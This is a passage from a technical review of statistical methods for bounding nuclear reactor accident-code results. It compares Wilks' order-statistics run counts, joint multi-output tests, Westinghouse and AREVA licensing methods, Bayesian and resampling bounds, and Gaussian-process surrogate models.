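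The table also shows a weakness in Pál and Makai's advice to check whether the outputs are dependent and, if they are not, to test them separately. Independent outputs are almost the worst case for separate tests. A joint bound on three independent outputs from their largest values takes 123 runs, only one fewer than Wald's procedure. Separate tests are nearly sufficient when the outputs have a strong positive correlation. In Pál and Makai's own examples, the joint figure was well below the separate ones at a correlation of 0.1 and equal to the lower of them at 0.7.

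They also simulated two normally distributed outputs, with bounds on each extending 2.5 estimated standard deviations in both directions. With 50 runs, the bounds jointly covered 95% of the distribution in 88% of samples when the correlation was 0.1 and in 94% when it was 0.9.

A correlation estimated from the sample is not a sound basis for reducing the run count. An ordinary correlation coefficient describes the whole distribution, while the confidence depends on whether the same runs are extreme in every output. A sample of 59 has only about three runs in the top 5% of each output, too few to measure this overlap. Wald's procedure and the joint count avoid the problem because they do not need the correlation.

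Orechwa (2005) responded to Nutt and Wallis's paper in the same journal with the three-page *Comments on ‘Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes’*. In November 2005 Pál and Makai restated their case for the joint test, including what they called the correct form of Wilks' formula for two or more outputs. They argued that separate results are not enough to declare a system safe, because the probability of meeting all the limits together is at most the lowest of the separate probabilities and may be well below it.

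Each side's formula is correct for its own definition, but they disagree about what the rule means. Mendizábal Sanz notes that the US text leaves it unclear whether the "high level of probability" applies to each criterion or to all of them together, and considers joint compliance the safer requirement for a regulator. Joint compliance is also the more natural goal for a safety analysis, because meeting the temperature limit does not make up for violating the oxidation limit.

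Under the joint reading, the number of runs needed depends on what the analyst wants to establish. Fifty-nine runs are enough to show joint compliance with fixed limits, provided every run meets all of them. The analyst needs 124 runs to also report the largest temperature, oxidation and hydrogen values as joint bounds.

### What the vendors' methods use

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* accepted Westinghouse's ASTRUM method on 5 November 2004 for large breaks in plants designed by Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering. ASTRUM replaced the company's response surfaces with order statistics, applied directly to the peak temperature, maximum local oxidation and core-wide oxidation from each run. The NRC staff noted that one tolerance statement can then cover all the numerical criteria, which is much closer to reading the criteria jointly than to testing each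 one separately.

The staff also found 95% high enough, because the method applies only to large breaks and already assumes a single failure in the safety systems. They accepted that ASTRUM could drop the earlier method's adjustments to the oxidation values and its separate corrections for effects that the response surfaces did not include. ASTRUM needs neither because each run follows the accident from start to finish and calculates all the outputs together. This preserves the natural correlation between the outputs, which separate response surfaces could distort.

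Framatome ANP, later called AREVA, published the first accepted version of its method as *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2003). Further revisions followed. The NRC's *AREVA, Inc. Regarding Final Safety Evaluation for Topical Report EMF-2103(P), Revision 3* (2016) records the 17 June 2016 final evaluation of Revision 3.

Westinghouse then moved to larger samples with its FULL SPECTRUM LOCA method, which covers breaks of all sizes. In slides for the NRC, Westinghouse (2017) explained that the new method allows more runs than ASTRUM did, and that larger samples give more accurate results. It maintained that ASTRUM "remains appropriate". It also reported correcting the processing, but the public version of the slides omits the details.

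The same year, Westinghouse applied for a patent on a way to use the extra runs, *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits*. It addresses a drawback of Wald's procedure, which treats each output once, in order. The first output gets a bound from the full sample, while later outputs benefit from the runs removed before them. Wald had seen this drawback in 1943, when he wrote that he would prefer a construction "entirely independent of the order of the variates".

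The patented procedure sets the bound for each output several times. At each step, the analyst sets one output's bound at its largest value among the remaining runs, then removes the run that produced it. When the analyst returns to that output, a lower value replaces the earlier bound. The permitted number of steps depends only on the sample size and the required level. For 95/95 limits, 124 runs allow three steps, 208 allow six and 286 allow nine.

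With 286 runs and three outputs, the analyst can cycle through temperature, oxidation and hydrogen three times. This treats the outputs more evenly than a single round, though the order still has some effect. With 208 runs, the analyst can take one step for hydrogen, one for oxidation and then four for temperature. The temperature bound is then the fourth largest value among the 206 runs left after the first two steps. If both removed runs had higher temperatures than this, it is the sixth largest value in the whole sample. The hydrogen bound is the largest of all 208 values, which is acceptable if hydrogen is far below its limit. Westinghouse recommends giving temperature the most steps and taking them last, since it is usually the most restrictive criterion.

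The analyst has to fix the sample size and the sequence before processing the results, as the patent specifies. Otherwise, the analyst could try different sequences until all the bounds were within the limits, which is another form of retrying after a failure.

Analysts have since applied FULL SPECTRUM LOCA to fuel that stays in the reactor longer than usual. Such fuel can break into fine fragments, which may escape if the cladding bursts. Kobelak, Barber and Bowman (2024), in *Adaptation of the FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology*, adapted the method to predict cladding rupture. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, applied the adaptation to Westinghouse plants with two, three and four coolant loops in *LOCA Analysis of Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal* (2024). EPRI aimed to show that small and intermediate breaks would not release fuel fragments.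 By 2026 the NRC had accepted the adaptation and was citing it in its evaluation of EPRI's report.

Rupture could also be added as a fourth criterion alongside temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. Wald's procedure would then need 153 runs to bound all four outputs. A joint count would still need only 59, and it would suit rupture well because rupture is a yes-or-no outcome for each fuel rod.

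## Bayesian versions of the bound

Unlike Wilks' method, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a particular plant meets the standard. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing what is known about the exceedance probability before the runs. The run results update the prior to a posterior, and the plant passes if the posterior gives at least 95% probability that the exceedance probability is below 5%. The number of runs needed depends on the prior and can be higher or lower than 59.

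### Updating a prior with the runs

If the exceedance probability is p, the chance of k exceedances in n runs is proportional to p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by this expression and rescales the product so that its total probability is 1. The calculation is simplest for a beta(d, e) prior, whose density is proportional to

p<sup>d−1</sup> (1 − p)<sup>e−1</sup>

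Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so the posterior is beta(d + k, e + n − k).

Mendizábal Sanz interprets the prior parameters d and e as the numbers of exceedances and non-exceedances in hypothetical earlier trials, even when they are not whole numbers. The prior mean of the exceedance probability is d/(d + e), and updating adds the observed exceedances to d and the observed non-exceedances to e.

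The upper credible limit is the 95th percentile of the posterior. If an analyst starts with a uniform prior on the exceedance probability, beta(1, 1), and then gets 59 runs with no exceedances, the posterior is beta(1, 60) and the credible limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup>, or 4.87%. The Clopper-Pearson limit for the same runs is the 95th percentile of beta(1, 59), or 4.95%.

A beta(1, 0) prior gives exactly the Clopper-Pearson limit. Using this prior, which some authors call the Wallis prior, is equivalent to assuming one earlier trial that ended in an exceedance. The prior is improper because its density has infinite area near p = 1, but a single run without an exceedance turns it into the uniform distribution. Mendizábal Sanz suggests that the imaginary exceedance may help explain why the Clopper-Pearson limit is known to be conservative.

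### How many clean runs each prior requires

With d = 1 and no exceedances, the posterior probability that p is above 5% is 0.95<sup>e+n</sup>. For this to be 5% or less, e + n must be at least 59, so each imaginary clean trial counted in e replaces one real run. Wilks' count of 59 runs corresponds to e = 0. The uniform prior requires 58 runs, and beta(1, 19), whose mean is 5%, requires 40.

Pál and Makai derive the uniform-prior formula, 1 − 0.95<sup>n+1</sup>, under the heading "Old Bayesian method". Their table lists 57 runs for 95/95, but the formula gives only 94.90% for 57 runs and first exceeds 95% at 58. They seem to have rounded the number of runs to the nearest whole number, as they did for Wilks' method.

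A more pessimistic prior raises the count. Beta(2, 1) represents two exceedances in three trials, and the posterior probability that p is above 5% is then

0.95<sup>n+2</sup> + (n + 2) × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>n+1</sup>

This is the sum for a second-order bound with n + 2 in place of n, so n + 2 must be 93 and the analyst needs 91 clean runs.

The Jeffreys prior, beta(½, ½), is a common choice when there is no earlier information, because it leads to the same conclusions whether the analyst works with the exceedance probability p or with another scale, such as the odds. It is equivalent to half an exceedance in one trial. The posterior probability that p is below 5% is 94.94% after 37 clean runs and 95.24% after 38, so 38 are enough.

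| Prior | Prior probability that p is below 5% | Runs needed with no exceedance | Runs needed with one exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta(1, 0), equivalent to Wilks' count | Not defined | 59 | 93 |
| beta(1, 1), uniform | 5% | 58 | 92 |
| beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 14% | 38 | 77 |
| beta(1, 19) | 62% | 40 | 74 |
| beta(2, 1) | 0.25% | 91 | 122 |

The Jeffreys prior requires fewer clean runs than beta(1, 19), although it is initially much less favourable to the plant. Its density is concentrated near 0 and 1. A few clean runs all but rule out the values near 1, leaving most of the remaining probability close to 0. One exceedance also rules out the values closest to 0, and the Jeffreys prior then requires more runs than beta(1, 19). The prior is far from neutral on whether a small probability is below 5%, although statisticians call it non-informative.

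### Credible limits and confidence limits

If the true exceedance probability is 5%, 38 runs will all be clean 14% of the time, and 40 runs will all be clean 13% of the time. A regulator who accepted either result would therefore be using a test with less than 95% confidence, even though the credible limit is below 5%.

Unlike the confidence level, the 95% in the credible limit applies to the plants that pass. Suppose the exceedance probabilities of 1,000 plants follow the beta(1, 19) prior, so that about 377 of them are above 5%. If an analyst makes 40 runs for each plant, about 322 plants have no exceedances and pass, and about 16 of these are above 5%. The regulator would therefore be right about 95% of the plants that pass. This result depends on the prior. If the exceedance probabilities were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 12% of the plants that passed would be above 5%.

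The confidence level doesn't depend on any assumption about the population of plants, because the limit on the error rate holds for each exceedance probability separately. But it doesn't give the share of passing plants that are safe. If every plant submitted had an exceedance probability of 6%, the 59-run test would pass only 2.6% of them, all of them wrongly.

The two approaches also treat extra runs differently. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the counts, so one exceedance in 93 runs gives the same credible limit whether the analyst planned 93 runs or added 34 after the first 59 failed. Extending a failed sample still raises a borderline plant's chance of passing, so a regulator who wants to control that chance needs a plan fixed in advance, whichever calculation the analyst uses. Discarding a failed sample and starting again is wrong under both approaches, since the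 posterior has to include every run.

### What a prior can rest on

Reliability engineers routinely use Bayesian methods to estimate how often equipment fails. They take the prior from databases of failures in similar equipment and update it with records from the system they are studying. For accident analysis, Mendizábal Sanz suggests basing the prior on previous analyses of the same accident in a plant of the same or very similar design, under similar operating conditions. Experiments in test facilities can also inform the prior.

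Experimental evidence can also enter the analysis before the runs, through the code's models. The IMTHUA method, described in workshop proceedings from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013), uses Bayesian inference to combine uncertainty in the inputs with uncertainty in the code's internal models, including uncertainty in the experimental data behind them. In criticality safety, which aims to prevent an accidental chain reaction in stored fuel, *Case Study on the Performance of Bayesian and Frequentist Statistical Approaches* (Vasiliev, Frankl and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches to interpreting validation results for used fuel.

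Earlier runs of the same code are the simplest case. Suppose an analyst starts with a uniform prior and counts 18 clean runs from an earlier analysis as if they came from the present plant. The prior for the new analysis is then beta(1, 19), and 40 new runs bring the total to 58. The uniform prior requires the same total, but 18 of these runs already existed. If the plant's owner has since raised its power, those 18 runs come from a different distribution, and the plant may now be less safe than they suggest.

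Mendizábal Sanz describes priors for an analyst who has only a rough estimate of the exceedance probability, say 2%. These priors match the estimate and add as little other information as possible. The result depends on the prior's weight as well as its mean. Beta(1, 49) and beta(2, 98) both have a mean of 2%, but beta(1, 49) requires 10 clean runs to reach a 95% probability of compliance, while beta(2, 98) gives 96% before any runs.

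Mendizábal Sanz, writing from a regulator's point of view, warns that evidence from a plant or accident that is not similar enough could distort the result, though a distortion towards caution might be acceptable. The effort of justifying a prior could also outweigh the gain in margin. That seems right for a fast code. The Korean study finished 3,500 runs in two weeks. At that speed, the 19 runs saved by a beta(1, 19) prior would take about two hours, and arguing with the regulator over the prior would almost certainly take longer. The effort could be worthwhile for a code that needs days per run.

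Bayesians reply that a cautious prior is an assumption too. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, argues that statistical inference rests on probability alone and that probabilities are personal. On this view, an analyst who picks beta(2, 1) because it is safe should state and defend that choice like any other. *Controlling principles for prior probability assignments in nuclear risk assessment* similarly proposes explicit rules for choosing priors in a field where critics could call the judgements behind the numbers "inscrutable". The rules turn limited information into a distribution with as much uncertainty as that information allows.

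The reply is less effective against Wilks' method itself. A calculation with a beta(1, 0) prior also gives 59 runs, but Wilks' derivation uses no prior, and its 95% confidence holds whatever the exceedance probability is. The reply does apply to anyone who treats that confidence as a 95% probability that this plant complies, because that interpretation requires a prior such as beta(1, 0), which few analysts would choose explicitly.

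### Priors on the whole distribution of results

A beta prior covers a single acceptance limit and gives a probability rather than a temperature. To get a Bayesian temperature bound without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of results, the analyst can put a prior on the whole distribution. Choi, Pourmohamad and Sansó (2025), in *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes*, do this for drug manufacturing, where tolerance intervals help to show that a process is consistent.

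A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over distributions. The analyst supplies a guess at the distribution of results and a weight a, which says how many runs the guess is worth. For any temperature, the share of results above it then has a beta prior with

- d = a × the share of the guessed distribution above that temperature
- e = a × the share at or below it

The runs update this prior as before, but at every temperature at once. The Bayesian tolerance limit is the lowest temperature at which the posterior probability of at least 95% coverage reaches 95%.

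Suppose the prior guess puts 5% of results above 2,200 °F. With a weight of 20, the prior for the probability of exceeding that temperature is beta(1, 19), and 40 clean runs (none above 2,200 °F) are enough to meet the 95/95 criterion. With a weight of 1, the prior is beta(0.05, 0.95), and five clean runs are enough. The smaller weight makes the test less cautious here, although it sounds more cautious. Under a Dirichlet process with a low weight, the results tend to be concentrated on a few values, so the exceedance probability is probably very close to 0 or 1, and a few clean runs leave only the values near 0. A plant with a true exceedance probability of 5% would pass this five-run test 77% of the time.

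A similar problem appears when the weight approaches zero. Choi and colleagues give 60 runs as a rough minimum in this case and describe the method as very close to Wilks', with a loss of about one observation. But with 60 runs their formula selects the second largest result, and Wilks' method requires 93 runs to use that result. The second largest of 60 falls below the true 95th percentile in 19% of samples. They also write that both methods select the second largest of 100 results, but their formula gives the third largest for the Bayesian bound. The formula differs from Wilks' method because a Dirichlet process with almost no weight lacks the imaginary exceedance in the beta(1, 0) prior.

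In their simulations with normally distributed data and a weight of 1, the bound was too low in 4.1% of 10,000 samples of 60 runs and in 18.0% of samples of 61. The extra run moved the bound from between the two largest results down to about the second largest. The error rate then fell slowly to 4.4% at 94 runs and jumped to 14.0% at 95.

A good guess with a large weight does much better than Wilks' bound. For samples of 100 from a normal distribution whose true 95th percentile was 3.29, Wilks' bound averaged 4.30 and was too low 3.6% of the time. A Dirichlet process with the correct guess and a weight of 100 gave an average of 3.80 and was too low only 0.6% of the time. However, the guess was the distribution that had generated the data, which an analyst would not know. When the guess was a normal distribution with a weight of 10 and the data had heavier tails, the bound was too low in 59%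 of samples of 10 results, 12% of samples of 100 and 6% of samples of 1,000.

Choi and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the weight and the guess from the data. For normally distributed data, its bounds were too low in 12% of samples of size 30 and 7% of samples of size 100. These error rates may be acceptable for a drug manufacturer who can add measurements later, but they do not meet a 95% confidence requirement.

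### A Bayesian bound tuned for confidence

*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (March 2026) is an attempt to combine the two approaches by adjusting a Bayesian calculation until it has the required confidence. The method uses a Gibbs posterior, which replaces the probability of the data with a measure of how badly each possible answer fits the data.

For the 95th percentile, this measure is the check loss. Take a candidate temperature q. Each result above q adds 0.95 times its distance from q to the loss, and each result below q adds 0.05 times its distance. Missing a high result therefore costs 19 times as much as overshooting a low one by the same amount, and the total is smallest when about 95% of the results lie below q. The posterior density of q is proportional to

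exp(−η × total loss)

multiplied by a prior, which is flat unless the analyst has real information about the percentile. The upper bound for 95% confidence is the 95th percentile of this posterior.

The number η, called the learning rate, sets the width of the posterior. A large η concentrates it around the best-fitting value and gives a low bound, while a small η spreads it out and gives a high one. The method tunes η in a loop:

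1. Draw about 200 new samples, each the size of the original, by picking results from the original sample with replacement.
2. Calculate the bound for each new sample with the current η.
3. Count how many of these bounds are at or above the 95th percentile of the original sample, which stands in for the unknown true percentile.
4. Lower η if the share is below the required confidence, raise it if the share is above, and repeat 10 to 20 times with smaller and smaller changes.

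The simulations used 90% confidence rather than 95%. For 95% coverage they had samples of 45, the smallest size at which Wilks' method can use the largest result, and 1,000 repetitions for each distribution:

| Distribution | True 95th percentile | Average Wilks bound | Average Gibbs bound | Wilks bounds high enough | Gibbs bounds high enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 2.21 | 2.03 | 90.7% | 90.5% |
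| Gamma, moderately skewed | 4.74 | 6.35 | 5.78 | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Pareto, with a very long tail | 4.47 | 12.89 | 7.21 | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Normal with 10% extreme values | 2.32 | 11.83 | 6.75 | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The Gibbs bound kept close to 90% confidence in all four cases, and its average excess over the true percentile was about a third smaller for the normal distribution and two-thirds smaller for the Pareto. The study also tested two Bayesian methods without this tuning. One of them gave a high enough bound in only 37% of the gamma samples, so a credible limit can be far from a confidence limit when the assumed model is wrong.

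The simulations also included samples too small for Wilks' method. At 90% coverage and 90% confidence, Wilks' method needs 22 results, but the Gibbs bound stayed near 90% confidence with as few as 15. It cannot do this for every distribution. At the 95/95 level, suppose slightly more than 5% of a code's results lie far above all the others. A sample of 58 misses all of them about 5.1% of the time, and it then looks just like a sample from a code without such results. Any bound calculated from that sample will be too low if the missing results are high enough. So no method can guarantee a finite 95/95 bound for every distribution from fewer than 59 runs, and a method that works with fewer must assume something about the tail.

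The Gibbs method's guarantee is only asymptotic. Its confidence approaches the required level as the sample grows, provided the distribution has a continuous, positive density at the percentile. For small samples, the evidence comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on the tuning. With samples of 22 from the Pareto distribution, the bound was high enough 90.0% of the time under a moderate setting, but only 74.2% and 71.3% of the time under two others with different starting values and step sizes.

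In one application, to 15 measurements of lead in air, the automatic tuning failed because η kept drifting towards zero, and a grid search replaced it. The aim was 75% coverage with 85% confidence. Wilks' method gave a bound of 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre and the Gibbs method gave 436, which lies between the 13th and 14th of the 15 ordered measurements. The exact confidence is 76% for the 13th and 92% for the 14th, so without further assumptions the Gibbs bound guarantees only 76% confidence.

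Another application shows that such choices can affect whether a product passes. A drug's measured potency had to stay between 90% and 110% of a reference value. There were 25 measurements, whereas Wilks' method needs 93 for a two-sided 95/95 interval. Tuning for total coverage gave an interval from 91.3% to 109.2%, which meets the specification. Tuning the same method to enclose the central 95% of the distribution gave 88.9% to 112.0%, which is outside the specification at both ends.

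The supplement recommends pilot runs of the tuning procedure to find good settings for each dataset. In a licensing analysis, this would let the analyst adjust the bound after seeing the results. The regulator would therefore need to approve the settings and the rule for handling failed tuning before the first run.

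## Parametric, resampling and surrogate-model alternatives

Wilks' method uses only the ranking of the results. Methods that also use the temperatures themselves or the inputs to each run often set the upper limit lower with the same number of runs, but they require assumptions about the shape of the distribution, whether the sample is large enough, or how the code behaves.

### The normal tolerance limit

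If peak temperatures follow a normal distribution, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The analyst has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation from the sample, so a bound with 95% confidence needs a larger multiple:

bound = sample mean + k × sample standard deviation

The factor k depends only on the number of runs and the required coverage and confidence. It allows for how far the true percentile may lie above the sample mean, measured in sample standard deviations. Over repeated samples, this distance multiplied by √n follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality parameter of 1.645√n. k is the 95th percentile of that distribution, divided by √n.

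Mendizábal Sanz gives the tolerance factor k as 2.02 for 59 runs, 1.89 for 124 and 1.73 for 1,000. The value for 59 runs matches a common approximation but is slightly below the exact factor of 2.03, so it gives about 94.8% confidence instead of 95%. With either value, average coverage is 97.5%, compared with 98.3% for the largest of 59 results.

In the earlier example, with a mean of 1,500 °F and a standard deviation of 100 °F, the normal limit from 59 runs averages 1,702 °F. This is 29 °F below the average Wilks bound from 59 runs and close to the average Wilks bound from 153 runs. With 59 runs, a plant with a true exceedance probability of 1% passes the normal test about 91% of the time, compared with 55% for Wilks' method. The normal limit also works with samples too small for Wilks' method. With 20 runs, for example, k is about 2.4.

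The improvement comes from using all 59 temperatures instead of only the hottest. But most of them lie near the middle of the distribution, so using them to estimate the tail depends entirely on the assumption of normality.

### When the tail is not normal

*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* tests this method on a lognormal distribution with a mean of 238 and a standard deviation of 70. The limit should be too low in 5% of samples, but it was too low in 17% of samples of 10 and 25% of samples of 30. The error rate rises with the sample size because k falls towards 1.645, and the allowance for sampling error no longer offsets the error from assuming a normal distribution. A rough calculation gives about 30% for samples of 59. With unlimited data the limit would settle at 353, always below the true 95th percentile of 367.

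The error can be much larger if a code's results fall into two groups. Suppose 93% of runs reach about 1,500 °F and 7% reach about 2,000 °F, with a standard deviation of 50 °F in each group. The 95th percentile is then 1,972 °F, inside the hotter group. The whole distribution has a mean of 1,535 °F and a standard deviation of 137 °F, so a typical sample of 59 gives a normal limit of about 1,813 °F, which is 159 °F too low. Two groups are realistic, since Chung's simulation of a test reactor produced a temperature distribution with two peaks.

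The analyst can test for normality first, but the usual tests reject it only when the data clearly contradict it, which small samples rarely do. Mendizábal Sanz argues that a safety analysis should instead assume the distribution is not normal unless there is strong evidence that it is. Taking logarithms makes lognormal data normal. The contamination study rejects such transformations for small samples, because the analyst cannot check whether the transformed tail is normal.

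### Interpolating between ranks

A milder assumption is that the distribution is smooth between neighbouring results. With 76 runs, the largest result is high enough with 98.0% confidence and the second largest with 89.9%. The analyst needs 95%, which lies between the two. In 1993 Beran and Hall proposed mixing the two results in the proportion that gives the required confidence:

0.63 × 98.0% + 0.37 × 89.9% = 95%

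If the two hottest runs reached 1,950 °F and 1,930 °F, the bound would be 0.63 × 1,950 + 0.37 × 1,930, or about 1,943 °F. Hutson's 1999 method interpolates by coverage instead of confidence.

Interpolation largely removes the sawtooth pattern in which extra runs make Wilks' bound more conservative. It hardly helps at 59 runs, where the largest result gets a weight of 0.99, but at 92 runs the second largest result gets almost all the weight.

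Mendizábal Sanz reports that linear interpolation is slightly conservative for smooth distributions. It may not be conservative when the results fall into two groups. If the 95th percentile lies at the bottom of the hotter group, a sample may have only one result in that group, with the next highest far below it. The interpolated bound then falls between the two, and with 76 runs the confidence can drop to almost 89.9%.

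### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a percentile would vary between samples by treating the existing sample as the whole distribution. For 200 runs, the analyst draws 200 values from the results with replacement and takes the 95th percentile of the new sample. After several thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of these percentiles estimates the uncertainty of the original estimate, and the 95th percentile of these percentiles can serve as an upper bound.

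Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss (2008), in *Controlled stratification for quantile estimation*, applied this to a large break simulated with the French code CATHARE. They varied 53 inputs, and each run took 20 minutes. With 200 runs, the estimated 95th percentile of peak cladding temperature was 926 °C, with a bootstrap standard deviation of 12 °C. With 1,000 runs it was 928 °C, with a standard deviation of 6 °C. Adding 1.645 standard deviations gives approximate upper bounds of 946 °C and 938 °C.

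The bootstrap is reliable only for large samples. With 76 runs, the natural estimate of the 95th percentile is the fourth largest result. In a bootstrap sample, the fourth largest value equals the largest original result only if that result is drawn at least four times, which happens about 2% of the time. It equals or exceeds the second largest original result about 14% of the time. Because 5% lies between these two figures, the bootstrap's 95% upper bound is the second largest of the 76 results. The exact confidence that this result bounds the true 95th percentile is 89.9% instead of 95%.

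Joucla and Probst (2006), in *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, proposed doing several hundred runs and using either the bootstrap or ranks, and applied both to an experiment in the LOFT test reactor. They argued that analysts had settled on 59 runs in the 1990s because computers were too slow for more. With several hundred runs, the bootstrap's error is much smaller, but Wilks' method also becomes much less conservative. With 200 runs, it can use the fifth largest result as the limit, with an exact confidence of 97%.

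### Building a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the slow code. In the first US demonstration, Boyack and colleagues used a response surface in seven inputs as the surrogate for the first temperature peak.

A quadratic surrogate model needs a short list of inputs because the number of coefficients grows quickly as inputs are added. A full quadratic formula has 36 coefficients for seven inputs and 1,128 for 46, and an ordinary fit needs at least one run per coefficient.

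A Gaussian process is more flexible, because the analyst need not choose a formula for the whole range of inputs. It assumes that similar inputs usually give similar temperatures, and the fit estimates how quickly the similarity fades as each input changes. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation that grows with distance from existing runs.

Iooss and Marrel (2018), in *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, describe the whole procedure for a medium-sized break in a Japanese test facility:

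1. They chose 27 uncertain inputs and gave each a probability distribution.
2. They ran CATHARE at 500 points spread evenly over the input ranges by Latin hypercube sampling. This is acceptable here because the runs serve to fit the surrogate, not to provide a ranked bound.
3. They tested which inputs affected the peak temperature, and kept 11.
4. They fitted a Gaussian process to the 500 results, adding the 11 inputs one at a time in order of importance. A second Gaussian process estimated the scatter caused by the 16 inputs they had left out.
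5. They compared the predictions with 600 further runs that they had not used in the fit.
6. They used the surrogate in place of the code to estimate the 95th percentile, which normally means sampling it many thousands of times and reading off the result.

The usual measure of accuracy in the fifth step is Q<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of the code's results. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Iooss and Marrel got 0.90. At that score, if the temperatures had a standard deviation of 100 °F, a typical prediction error would be about 32 °F. Four inputs were enough to reach about 0.8, and one of them, the friction between steam and water in the pipes leaving the core, accounted for 59% of the variance.

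Iooss and Marrel report a more accurate estimate of the 95th percentile than a direct estimate from the same number of runs. A full comparison should also count the validation runs. If the 600 runs form a simple random sample, they give a 95/95 Wilks bound by themselves, at about the 21st largest result, with an average coverage of about 96.5%.

Neural networks can approximate codes with many inputs, but an ordinary network gives a prediction without a standard deviation. The analyst has to estimate the network's error separately, for instance by training several networks and comparing their predictions, or by testing one on code runs not used in training.

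### The surrogate's own error

Sampling a surrogate a million times practically eliminates sampling error, but the result is the percentile of the surrogate, which may differ from that of the code. Cannamela and colleagues compared several approaches on their large break:

| Method | Runs of the code | Estimated 95th percentile | Standard deviation from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 1,000 | 928 °C | 6 °C |
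| Direct estimate | 200 | 926 °C | 12 °C |
| Linear formula in 10 inputs | 30 | 932 °C | about 0 |
| Gaussian process | 100 | 912 °C | about 0 |
| Gaussian process | 200 | 917 °C | about 0 |

The Gaussian process fitted to 200 runs gave 917 °C, 11 °C below the best direct estimate. Based on the last column alone, the Gaussian process estimate would appear more precise than the direct one.

Surrogates are less reliable in the tail because few of the fitted runs lie there and a fit that minimises the average error depends mostly on the middle. They also tend to smooth out extremes. If a surrogate explains 70% of the variance by predicting the average temperature for each set of inputs, its predictions have 84% of the true standard deviation. For normally distributed temperatures with a standard deviation of 100 °F, the surrogate's 95th percentile would be about 27 °F too low.

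A surrogate with a good overall score can still have this problem. In tests on the 1,000 runs, the Gaussian process fitted to 100 runs explained 66% of the variance and the linear formula only 9%. But the linear formula placed 56% of the code's hottest 5% of runs in its own hottest 5%, while the Gaussian process placed only 40% there. The Gaussian process fitted to 200 runs placed 74% there, but its percentile was still too low, so identifying most of the hot runs does not guarantee an accurate percentile either.

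Even the overall score can mislead when there are few validation runs. *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010), which fits a Gaussian process to 100 CATHARE runs of a large break, warns that a randomly chosen test sample can give a badly wrong score. Validating a percentile is harder, because 100 new random runs contain only about five from the top 5%.

Mendizábal Sanz accepts surrogates for propagating uncertainty if they include the most influential inputs, do not understate the spread of the results, and are at least as conservative as the original code. His acceptance criterion for a surrogate leaves out the surrogate's error, which he assumes is small. The 11 °C error in the French example might be harmless for a plant with a large margin, but a regulator would need evidence of the error's size.

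### Using a surrogate only to choose the runs

One way to avoid this problem is to use the surrogate to choose the inputs for the code runs, and to calculate the percentile from the code's own results. A poor surrogate then wastes runs, but the temperatures still come from the code.

In stratified sampling, the analyst evaluates the surrogate for a very large number of random inputs and divides them into bands by predicted temperature. Cannamela and colleagues give an example with four bands: the lower half, the next 40%, the next 5% and the top 5%. The analyst runs the code equally often in each band, so half the runs fall in the top 10% of predictions, and weights the results by each band's true share of the inputs. This reduces the variance of the estimated tail probability by at least 90% if the surrogate is nearly perfect, but doubles it if the surrogate is unrelated to the code.

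Importance sampling uses the surrogate to choose where to shift the input distribution. Each run is then weighted by the density of its inputs under the original distribution divided by their density under the shifted one. The version that Cannamela and colleagues tested works only when there is a single dangerous region. For a function with two equally important regions, the search for a good shifted distribution did not converge.

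They applied both methods to the reactor case, using the crude linear formula as a guide and 200 further runs in each test. Stratified sampling gave 928 °C and 929 °C, with standard deviations of 7 °C and 10 °C. Importance sampling gave 929 °C and 924 °C, with standard deviations of 10 °C and 8 °C. A direct estimate from 200 runs had a standard deviation of 12 °C, so both methods reduced it modestly, but fitting the formula required 30 extra runs.

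Stratified sampling with the Gaussian process from 100 runs gave 917 °C, which the paper describes as biased. But the standard deviation was 9 °C, so the difference from 928 °C could easily be due to chance.

Wilks' run counts do not apply to weighted runs, and the confidence of these estimates is only approximate. A third method, the control variate, keeps the simple random sample and adjusts only the weights. Suppose 14 of 200 random runs fall in the surrogate's top 5%, where 10 would be expected. The sample probably contains too many hot runs, so the analyst gives those 14 a combined weight of 5% instead of 7%. The improvement is smaller, but the unweighted runs still provide an exact Wilks bound as a check.

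### Carrying the error into the bound

A Gaussian process can directly account for the surrogate's error. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification of a risk measurement from a thermal-hydraulic code* (2019) describes two ways to calculate the percentile. The plug-in approach uses only the mean prediction for each set of inputs. The full approach generates many functions that match the known runs and vary elsewhere according to the standard deviations of the predictions. Each function has its own 95th percentile, and the spread of these percentiles measures the uncertainty from inputs that were not run. The analyst can set the upper bound at the value that 95% of these percentiles fall below.

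This bound relies on the Gaussian process giving realistic standard deviations. Iooss and Marrel checked theirs by counting how many of the 600 validation runs fell within the predicted intervals. The counts were close to the expected numbers with the second Gaussian process for the scatter, but the intervals tended to be too wide without it. If a code's temperature jumps at some threshold, the intervals could be too narrow, because the method assumes that temperature varies in a similar way across the whole input range.

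Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by ranking the surrogate's errors on fresh runs. For each fresh run, the analyst subtracts the predicted temperature from the code's result. With 19 fresh runs, the limit for a new run is its predicted temperature plus the largest of these differences, and the code's result has a 95% chance of staying below that limit. The reasoning is the same as for the largest of 19 temperatures.

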